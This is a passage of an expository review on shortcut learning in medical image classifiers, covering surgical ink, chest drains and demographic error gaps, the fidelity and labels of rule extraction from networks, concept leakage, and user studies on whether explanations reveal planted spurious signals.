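The lesions were the same each time, so little besides the ink could have caused the 41 extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that many melanomas in the training pictures had ink around them. Heat maps also indicated that the ink was responsible, but the experiment had already made that clear. Cropped photographs gave fewer false alarms than photographs that never had any ink, which suggests that something else around the lesions was also misleading the network, or that the network does better when the lesion fills the frame.

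The researchers started this test from the cue, not from an unexplained drop in accuracy. Doctors draw on lesions that they plan to remove, and those are more likely to be melanomas. Someone who didn't know about this practice would have had no reason to test surgical pen marks.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, and the team calculated the AUC separately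 for each group.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The expert suspected the problem, identified its cause and supplied the labels for the test, without needing data from another hospital or an explanation of the network.

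This comparison is less conclusive than the ink comparison, since collapsed lungs without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see. It is still the best evidence among these cases for the value of expert review, and it shows that experts can examine a model's errors instead of its rules.

### Errors by sex and skin type

Companies often sell classifiers without revealing how they work. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test faces showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

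| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

How much of this an overall score reveals depends on who is in the test set. If group *g* makes up a share $s_g$ of the pictures and has an error rate $e_g$, the overall rate is

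$$E = \sum_g s_g\, e_g.$$

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection but only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark. If the new collection had IJB-A's mix of people, the same Microsoft classifier, with the same error rate for each group, would have an overall error of about 2.2% instead of 6.3%.

Buolamwini and Gebru had to choose the groups in advance. Earlier studies had found more errors for women and for Black people, but splitting the results by sex alone or skin type alone would have hidden how much worse the services did on darker-skinned women. The dermatologist helped make the groups reliable but did not discover the fault.

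Buolamwini and Gebru did not establish the cause. African portraits tended to be of lower quality, so they repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent. They found the same pattern, which makes picture quality an unlikely explanation. But they wrote that darker skin may not be fully responsible, because it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training pictures.

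### How common such tests are now

Tests on outside data are still uncommon in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, published in October 2026, found that only 18.8% of studies had run such tests, and those studies typically reported lower performance on the outside data. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review from 2026, lists a study that measured how closely a program's outlines of skin lesions overlapped with the correct ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

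Newer networks have not solved the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), which examines shortcuts in a model trained on both X-rays and text, cites a comparison of network designs across four public chest X-ray collections. No design consistently performed well when the source of the images changed, and the quality and origin of the data mattered more than the design.

One outside test also covers only one kind of change. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* distinguishes tests on later patients, other places, other devices and other populations, and warns that passing one is no evidence that a model will pass the others. Performance can drop even within the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 detector that had an AUC of 0.76 on its original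 test patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution almost a year later.

### Why a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret

A test score contains no information about what went wrong, and a shortcut is only one possible cause. Shenouda and colleagues had to look for the reason by retraining the network on the second set, adjusting it in other ways and dividing the original patients differently 200 times.

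*Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a network with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for eye diseases that was right for only 64.7% of 68 patients in a clinic. The paper lists four probable causes. One is that photographs of the same patient were in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept each patient's photographs in a single set, a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms fell from 0.931 to 0.623, even without a change of clinic. Another is that about half of the clinic's patients had healthy eyes, compared with a fifth of the test pictures. An expert looking for a spurious cue in this network might have found none, or one that barely mattered.

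Gaps between groups can mislead in the same way. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may seem to do worse on one group because that group has more of the hard cases, so it gives every group the same mix of findings. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for overlaps between groups in breast X-rays and found no significant link between race and missed abnormalities, though distorted tissue did make a miss more likely.

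Earlier studies had found that networks detected collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), researchers searched for groups of X-rays on which such networks did badly, and the results led them to suspect chest drains, plastic tubes that were also more common in one sex. The gap between the sexes was significant on test sets with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced the sexes for drains. Someone who had seen only the first result might have tried to fix the balance of men and women, even though drains caused most of the gap.

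### What a tester has to suspect already

Testing on outside data reveals a shortcut only if the correlation behind it doesn't hold in that data. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs in every hospital, so a network that detects drains may pass a test at each of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions correlated with COVID-19 in both of their datasets, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data was probably spurious too. Although their study can be cited in favor of testing, they concluded that outside tests alone may not be enough and that explanations should be a condition of clinical use.

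Splitting the results by group doesn't require a second hospital, but someone has to think of the groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that testers usually split by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, and so miss failures linked to unrecorded properties of the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered labelling every important subgroup in advance, but this can be practically impossible and still depends on what the person writing the list knows. Looking through errors is less work, but a rare and dangerous subgroup may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern.

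They also used a program to cluster images by the network's internal features. Among the X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. A radiologist shown these clusters would probably see the difference quickly. On bone X-rays, though, the clusters did not usefully separate the subgroups.

### Rules as a source of hypotheses

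None of the five investigations used a readable rule-set, but one could have helped in some of them. Suppose the rule "collapsed lung if chest drain" had been extracted from the network that Oakden-Rayner examined. If the rule describes the network correctly, the network should miss collapsed lungs without a drain and raise false alarms when a drain remains after the lung has recovered. A tester could collect both kinds of X-ray and, if the network did well on them, drop the suspicion that it relies on drains. If every collapsed lung in the test set had had a drain, Oakden-Rayner would have had no such errors to notice, but the rule would still have included the drain.

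The same goes for links that hold at every hospital. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* suggests testing where the link is known to break, such as in a ward that X-rays all patients in the same position, whether sick or healthy. Reviewers would have to suspect that position matters before searching for such a ward, and a rule that mentioned shoulders could lead them to suspect it.

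Rules would have been less useful for the pneumonia networks. The traces that identified the hospital covered most of the image and probably came partly from the scanner and the image processing. Labels taken from a list of objects would probably have hidden these traces, as happened with the blue padding.

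## Do the rules and their labels describe what the network does?

A rule that mentions chest drains helps a tester only if the network relies on chest drains. Extracted rules can be wrong about this if their predictions differ from the network's, or if the label on a predicate doesn't match what its filter responds to.

### Fidelity with two classes and with ten

Padalkar and colleagues measured the fidelity of NeSyFOLD's rules, which is how often they predicted the same class as the network they came from. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column gives fidelity after retraining with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few filters.

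| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Fidelity, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| The same and kitchen | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Five rooms | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Ten rooms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
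| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The rules for ten rooms disagreed with the network on more than half of the pictures. The rules classified only 42% of the pictures correctly, or 44% after retraining, compared with the network's 70%. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes require more filters, so turning the filters into ones and zeros loses more information. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rules for 43 traffic signs matched their network better than the rules for five rooms did. Padalkar and colleagues think the clear edges in pictures of signs help.

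Even the high scores need some care, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. Suppose the network has accuracy *a* and the rules have accuracy *b*. If their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over *k* classes, they will agree on a share

$$ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{k-1}$$

of the pictures. For bathrooms and bedrooms this comes to 0.89, not far below the measured 0.93. For ten rooms it is 0.31, compared with 0.46. The rules do follow the network in both cases, but most of the agreement on the easy task comes from pictures that any decent classifier would get right.

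A reviewer looking for faults needs rules that match the network on the pictures it misclassifies. If a network is right 97% of the time, a rule-set that never made a mistake would have a fidelity of 0.97 but would reveal none of the network's errors.

Townsend and colleagues offer more direct evidence from ERIC, the earlier system, with three photographs that the rules and the network misclassified in the same way. One is a forest road that both classified as a desert road. The rule responsible requires grass and no response from three tree filters, and the picture may have had too few trees to activate them. Three examples can't show how often this happens, and the rules and the network could reach the same answer for different reasons. Still, a rule that accounts for one of the network's mistakes is useful to an auditor.

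### What ones and zeros leave out

A network's last layers use the exact strength of each filter's response, and ordinary training adjusts the filters to suit those layers. Rule extraction keeps only whether each response was above a threshold.

Suppose a network labels a picture "bathroom" when its bathtub filter responds more strongly than its cooker filter, and "kitchen" when the reverse is true. The bathtub and cooker responses are 9 and 5 for one picture, and 5 and 9 for another. If both thresholds are 4.4, both filters count as active on both pictures. A rule that uses only these two predicates therefore gives both pictures the same label, which must differ from the network's label for at least one of them. Adding predicates might separate the pictures, but it makes the rules longer. Townsend and colleagues found this trade-off in ERIC, where longer rules had higher fidelity.

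How much the lost information matters depends on how people use the rules. If a hospital replaces the network's last layers with the rule-set, the rules determine the classifications, and it no longer matters what the original network would have answered. But the rule-set is less accurate, and few hospitals would accept 42% accuracy when the network scores 70%.

If the hospital keeps the network and reads the rules as a description of it, the rules can miss a bias the network has, or suggest one it lacks, wherever the two disagree. On some of the 54% of room pictures where they disagree, the network could be relying on a watermark that no rule mentions. A strange rule that decides other pictures might not describe anything in the network. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that experts recommend new training data, but they base this suggestion on high fidelity, which they say holds "at least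 for a small number of classes".

### Training filters to switch on and off

One reply is to train the network so that there is less to lose. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, assign a few filters to each class and train those filters to be fully on for pictures of that class and fully off for all others. For picture *n* and filter *j*, they subtract the filter's threshold from its norm and squeeze the result into a number $s_{nj}$ between 0 and 1. If the target $t_{nj}$ is 1 for filters assigned to the picture's class and 0 for the rest, training with *N* pictures and *F* filters adds the penalty

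$$-\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n,j}\big[t_{nj}\log s_{nj} + (1-t_{nj})\log(1-s_{nj})\big]$$

to the usual classification error. The penalty is small when every filter is close to its target, and rounding $s_{nj}$ to 0 or 1 then changes little.

The best results came from choosing each class's filters at random before training. The table compares them with NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp.

| | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Predicates |
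|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rooms, Elite BackProp | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| Ten rooms, new method | 61% | 63% | 29 |
| Traffic signs, Elite BackProp | 85% | 85% | 99 |
| Traffic signs, new method | 95% | 95% | 43 |
| All seven tasks, Elite BackProp | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| All seven tasks, new method | 87% | 87% | 17 |

This is a large improvement and supports the view that ones and zeros were the main problem. But the rules for ten rooms still disagree with the network on more than a third of the pictures. The higher fidelity also applies only to a network trained in this way, so it doesn't help someone auditing a classifier already in use. When the researchers first trained the network normally for 50 rounds and then chose the filters that responded most strongly to each class, average fidelity was 79%, no better than before. The method apparently works by reshaping the filters, and it works less well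 when it starts from what they have already learned.

Extracted rules can be accurate even when their fidelity to the network is low. In another variant, the researchers trained the filters with the new penalty alone, so the network's last layers never learned to classify. The extracted rules were right on 79% of the pictures on average but agreed with the network on only 24%.

### Keeping the exact numbers

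Another option is to let each rule use the exact responses. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) replaced a network's last layers with a decision tree in which each branch depends on a weighted sum of many responses. On a ten-class set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, their best tree misclassified 11.7% of the test pictures, about one percentage point more than the network. The best conventional tree, which tests one response per branch, misclassified 23.4% and had 5,567 nodes.

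The researchers also tested whether the tree describes what the network does, using a picture of an oddly shaped bag that both had misclassified as a shoe. The tree's weights indicated that the relevant branch depends on the upper left of the picture, where a bag usually has a corner and a shoe has a gap. When the researchers drew in the missing corner, the network and the tree both classified the picture as a bag. This is only one picture, but the tree's weights correctly indicated which change would alter the network's classification.

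The tree has 11 branching points, but each one combines between 32 and 219 responses, and no expert can read a sum of 219 unnamed numbers as a rule. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore draw maps of the image regions each branch uses, so readers still have to interpret something like a heat map.

### How well the labels fit

The labels could be wrong even if fidelity were perfect. Padalkar and colleagues checked NeSyFOLD's labels on three tasks with three classes each. They took test pictures that the rules had classified correctly, found the active predicates in the rule that applied, and hid everything except the regions each predicate's filter responded to. A label counted as fitting a picture if a person could clearly see any of the label's concepts in what remained.

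A label that names several concepts passes this test more easily, and the share of fitting labels rose when the program was allowed to use longer ones. Labels also fitted better after retraining with Elite BackProp. However, the test covers only correctly classified images, so it may miss mislabelled filters that contribute to errors. For example, the label "bed" could fit a filter's responses in every correctly classified bedroom even if the filter also responds to sofas, which would show up only in misclassified living rooms.

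### Three rules for three rooms

Labels matter even more in NeSyViT, the system described in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, because its rules are very short. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares, shares information among all of them, and produces 768 numbers that summarise the whole picture. It has no filters that rules could refer to, so NeSyViT replaces the usual last layer with a sparse concept layer of 128 artificial neurons. Each neuron combines the 768 numbers into an activation between 0 and 1.

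Three penalties, or losses, shape this layer during training. The first, the supervised contrastive loss, makes pictures of the same class produce similar activations. If $z_i$ is the list of activations for picture *i*, scaled to a standard length, and $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures of its class in the current batch, the loss for that picture is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)},$$

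where *τ* controls how sharply the loss separates similar pictures from dissimilar ones. The second, the entropy loss, is an average over all activations *z* of

$$-z\log z-(1-z)\log(1-z).$$

This is 0.69 for an activation of 0.5 and 0.06 for one of 0.99, so minimizing it pushes activations towards 0 or 1, where rounding changes them little. The third loss, the sparsity loss, is the average activation, and minimizing it keeps most neurons off for any one picture. After training, the system rounds the activations and passes them to FOLD-SE-M, as NeSyFOLD does.

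The resulting models classified an average of 98% of test pictures correctly across the same seven tasks, compared with 93% for ordinary transformers. Because the rules make the decision, readers don't need to check whether they describe it faithfully. The ordinary transformers are separate models and may rely on different shortcuts.

For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules were enough for an accuracy of 99%:

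| Order | Class | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bedroom | "bed1" is active |
| 2 | Bathroom | "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1" is not active |
| 3 | Kitchen | "refrigerator2" is active |

The second rule makes sense because the rules apply in order. A picture reaches it only if the model has found no bed. If the model finds no kitchen equipment either, bathroom is the only class left.

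The model would classify a photograph of an empty hallway or a garage as a bathroom. The first rule does not apply because there is no bed, and the second applies because there is no fridge or cooker. No rule requires a toilet, a sink or a bath, and a test set containing only three kinds of room would never expose this. An advantage of short rules is that a reader can see the problem in seconds.

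That prediction assumes the labels are right. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* reports that the "bed" neuron consistently responded to beds but the other two neurons responded to mixed features, and it concludes that some labels can mislead. The labelling method was designed for filters, which tend to respond to one kind of thing in one place. We therefore can't be sure how the model handles a hallway until someone tests it.

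### Labels that cannot be right

The preprint's appendix contains another rule-set for the same three rooms, in which the neuron labelled "shower_screen1" would be better named "not a bedroom". The first rule is "bedroom if 'shower_screen1' is not active". If the neuron detected only shower screens, this rule would classify the empty hallway as a bedroom, along with almost every kitchen, since few kitchens have a shower screen. The models for this task had an average accuracy of 99%, with almost no variation between runs, so the neuron must be active on nearly all kitchens.

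The rules for ten rooms contain a stranger example. Two neurons are labelled "bed1" and "bed2". For a picture that no other rule claims first, they work like this:

| "bed1" | "bed2" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Not active | Bedroom |
| Active | Active | Home office |
| Not active | Active | Waiting room, unless "bathtub1" is active |

Waiting rooms don't have beds, yet the models must have classified some of them correctly. Each class makes up a tenth of the pictures, so missing every waiting room would have limited accuracy to 90%, and the models reached 94%. The two neurons seem to encode three classes together, and "bed" describes at most part of that code. An expert who trusted the labels would report that the model recognises home offices by their beds. That could be true, since some people work in a spare bedroom, but the labels are poor evidence for it.

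Looking at more pictures from the same collection may not settle what a neuron means. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to both could mean "doctor" or "male", and no example in that text can show which. Similarly, if every wolf stood on snow and nothing else did, "wolf" and "snow" would be equally good names for a neuron. Telling them apart would take a picture of, say, a wolf on grass, and advocates of testing on other data already recommend looking for such cases.

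### What a very short rule-set leaves out

On average, NeSyViT's rule-sets for the 43 traffic signs had 43 rules, which used 44 distinct predicates a total of 51 times. If every rule has at least one predicate, at least 35 of the 43 rules have exactly one. At least 37 of the 44 predicates appear only once. Most rules therefore probably amount to "this sign if this sign's neuron is active".

Such a rule would explain very little. If the neuron for stop signs had learned to respond to the pole, or to a tree that stood behind many of the photographed signs, the rule would look the same, so a reader could not see the bias inside the neuron.

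This is an inference from the counts, and nobody has confirmed it by examining the 44 neurons. It is plausible because the contrastive loss rewards neurons for separating classes, whatever feature they use, and the researchers gave the other two losses almost no weight for traffic signs. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* also states that each neuron is encouraged to activate mainly for one class. The sparse-filter method assigns filters to classes directly, and its rule-sets for traffic signs averaged 43 predicates for 43 signs.

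Some evidence suggests that the filters do respond to sensible features. When Padalkar, Lee and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activated their sparse filters, the bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter to beds, and the kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. But they looked at only three pictures per filter, and a filter's strongest responses need not resemble its borderline ones.

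The argument also raises doubts about counting predicates as a measure of readability. Any classifier, however opaque, has a rule-set with one predicate per class, such as "wolf if the wolf output is the highest" and "husky if the husky output is the highest". That rule-set has perfect fidelity and is as short as possible, but a reader learns nothing from it. People find longer rule-sets harder to follow, but that doesn't mean shorter ones contain more useful information. For finding biases, a rule with several parts, such as "bathtub, no bed", may be more useful than a rule with one predicate that stands for the whole class.

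A very short rule-set can still save a reviewer work, since examining 44 neurons is much easier than examining thousands. The reviewer can use it as a list of neurons to inspect, but has to find the bias by inspecting them.

### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models have a related problem called concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept itself doesn't contain.

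Suppose a model scores every animal for "pointed ears", a feature that wolves and huskies share. It gives every wolf 0.8 and every husky 0.6. Both scores count as "yes", so the model is perfectly accurate about ears. But its second step can still separate the two animals completely by checking whether the score is above 0.7. A reader would see "pointed ears" as the reason for the answer, when the real reason is whatever made the wolves' scores higher, which might be snow.

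*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage by comparing the predicted concept, $\hat p$, with the true one, $t$. If the predicted concept tells more about the class than the true one does, the leakage is

$$\frac{I(\hat p; y) - I(t; y)}{H(y)},$$

and otherwise it is zero.

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class *y*, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the example, with equal numbers of wolves and huskies, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty and the predicted score removes all of it, so the ears have a leakage of 1, the maximum.

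Concepts can leak even when people have labelled them for training, and measuring how accurately a model predicts them doesn't reveal the leakage (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect the model's performance, and proposes training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second does better, the predicted concepts must contain extra information.

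Real models leak to very different degrees. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and about 0.10 for two more elaborate designs. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class from the picture rather than from its concepts. A low score can mean that the concepts contain no hidden information or that the model doesn't use them, which is worse for the reader. These figures come from a single training run of each model.

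*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures so that they contain no information about the picture or its class. If a model retrained on the shuffled labels still classifies well, it must be getting its information some other way. In the paper's tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" design, which learns concepts without human labels, leaked strongly because its last step reads class information from the exact activations.

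Measurements of leakage are still uncertain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. Some researchers also doubt that models should avoid leakage altogether. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models are designed to let information bypass the concepts, and that removing the bypass can make them much worse at their task. Engineers therefore have a good reason to keep the bypass, but a model could easily use a shortcut through it that a reviewer would not see in the concepts.

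Turning scores into ones and zeros blocks the kind of leakage in the ears example, since 0.8 and 0.6 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this as having an improvised bottleneck. This step lowers NeSyFOLD's fidelity, but it also protects readers from one form of hidden information. It doesn't protect them from a neuron that is fully on for the wrong reason, like the "shower screen" neuron in kitchens. Because neither NeSyFOLD nor NeSyViT trains its predicates to match named concepts, their labels could match what the predicates mean less closely than in a concept bottleneck model.

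### Faults that have no name

If the labelling program's list of names doesn't include "ink mark", no rule will mention ink marks, even if the network uses surgical ink to diagnose melanoma. The filter that responds to the ink would probably be named after whatever the annotators had marked in the same place, such as "skin".

To extend the list, Padalkar and colleagues suggest using a program that outlines objects automatically, or labelling the filters by hand where no annotated pictures exist. The NeSyViT paper describes plans to try language models that accept pictures. These models would have a much larger vocabulary, but they might still describe a photograph of a marked lesion as "a mole" and leave out the ink.

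Labelling by hand has limits too. One of the ERIC filters that Townsend and colleagues named responded to pictures with various things in the centre, including cars, a lake and planks of wood. They gave it the stopgap name "TreesMisc" and suggested that it might have picked up a regularity that people don't immediately see. One rule for desert roads requires this filter to be inactive, and nobody can judge from the name whether that is reasonable. The right word also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient.

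Showing the reader the pictures behind each label would avoid part of this problem. A dermatologist who saw the ten photographs that most strongly activated a filter might notice ink in all of them, whatever label the program had given the filter.

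## Will an expert notice a fault nobody has pointed out?

Rules and pictures can show a fault without the reader recognising it as one. A dermatologist examining a mole, for example, may well overlook the ink beside it. In the earlier experiments where people did spot shortcuts, the researchers had made the task easier in ways that someone auditing a real classifier usually can't count on. The students who noticed snow behind the wolves saw only ten pictures, including two revealing mistakes, and Wong and colleagues asked participants directly whether a pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings.

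### Planted tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what it is. In its motivating example, an engineer receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

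To create faulty classifiers, the researchers planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. One dataset had 12,282 training X-rays of hands to be sorted into five age groups, and the tag was added to those of children just before puberty. The other datasets were knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

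A network can ignore a planted signal, so the researchers measured how far each one relied on it. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for picture *x*, and *j* is the class with the planted tag, the spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x \text{ with tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

Suppose a classifier puts 100 untagged X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty". If pasting in the tag changes 90 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals in every class.

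They then compared the heat maps of spurious and normal classifiers, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and above 0.75 as high. The measure for known faults compares the spurious classifier's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good. The measure for unknown faults compares the two classifiers' maps of ordinary, untagged pictures. If the maps look alike, a reviewer who has no tagged pictures will see nothing wrong. The false alarm measure compares the two classifiers' maps of tagged pictures. If the maps look alike, the normal classifier will appear to rely on the tag too.

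The table gives the results on hand X-rays for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the heat maps of many slightly altered copies of a picture.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault (high is good) | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Unknown fault (high is bad) | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The maps were fairly good at highlighting a tag that was in the picture, but poor at showing that a classifier relied on blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for the normal classifier, which ignored it. Someone who checked the map for a tagged X-ray could therefore wrongly reject the normal classifier.

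The middle row is harder to interpret because the two classifiers' maps of ordinary pictures did look different. Their similarity was 0.39, which is weak on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, and this is reasonable for a human reviewer, who normally has only one classifier and can't compare its maps with those of a normal one. A map of an untagged picture also can't highlight a tag.

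The other two kinds of explanation also required the user to suspect the right fault. For concept scores, the user supplies pictures of a concept, and TCAV calculates how sensitive a class is to it. The scores revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the spurious classifiers from the normal ones. The third method ranks the training pictures by their influence on the classifier's answer for a chosen picture. To find the tag, a user has to choose a tagged picture and then notice that the top-ranked training pictures also have tags.

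### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either one of the three kinds of explanation or only the classifier's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

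| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who hadn't been warned of a possible hidden fault did not conclusively reject the spurious classifiers with any of the methods. Among those who had been warned, only the users of concept scores conclusively rejected them. The warning didn't help without an explanation, since participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious classifier a 4 even when warned.

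The explanations had some effect on people who hadn't been warned. Those who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the spurious classifier 3, one point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanations rated both the same. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the people who saw explanations were hesitant. In a hospital, such hesitation might prompt a proper test, but the testers would not learn from it what to look for.

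This is the most direct evidence on whether people notice unannounced faults, and it is discouraging. It is weaker evidence about domain experts reading rules, because the participants saw post hoc explanations of opaque networks. The researchers also did not recruit experts on dogs, although they write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

A rule-set would remove one obstacle for users of heat maps, who have to pick a picture that contains the tag. A program like FOLD-SE-M learns its rules from all the training pictures, including the tagged ones. If the network relied on the tag, a filter that responds to it could appear in a rule even if nobody had suspected the tag. However, the filter's label might not mention the tag.

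### A program in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that some post hoc explanations may be effective. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious network or a normal one. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks of each kind, then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30.

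The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D,$$

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues used plain accuracy as the score. Guessing gives 0.5.

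The program identified spurious networks from their heat maps with 99% to 100% accuracy on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, and 72% to 83% on simpler flat shapes. On the 3D shapes, its accuracy was at least 98% even when the picture had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. So the heat maps contained evidence of the shortcut in places where a person would not think to look.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't perceive this evidence, and want researchers to develop ways of extracting it. Their program learned from dozens of networks with exactly the shortcut it then had to detect, an advantage no auditor has. A program trained on networks that rely on stripes might not recognise one that relies on surgical ink. They have shown, at least for toy pictures, that the failure in the earlier study was partly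 a failure to read evidence that was present.

### Clinicians and a biased assistant

Domain experts might do better, since they know what a sensible explanation looks like. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came with no AI help, six with a model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps for the predictions.

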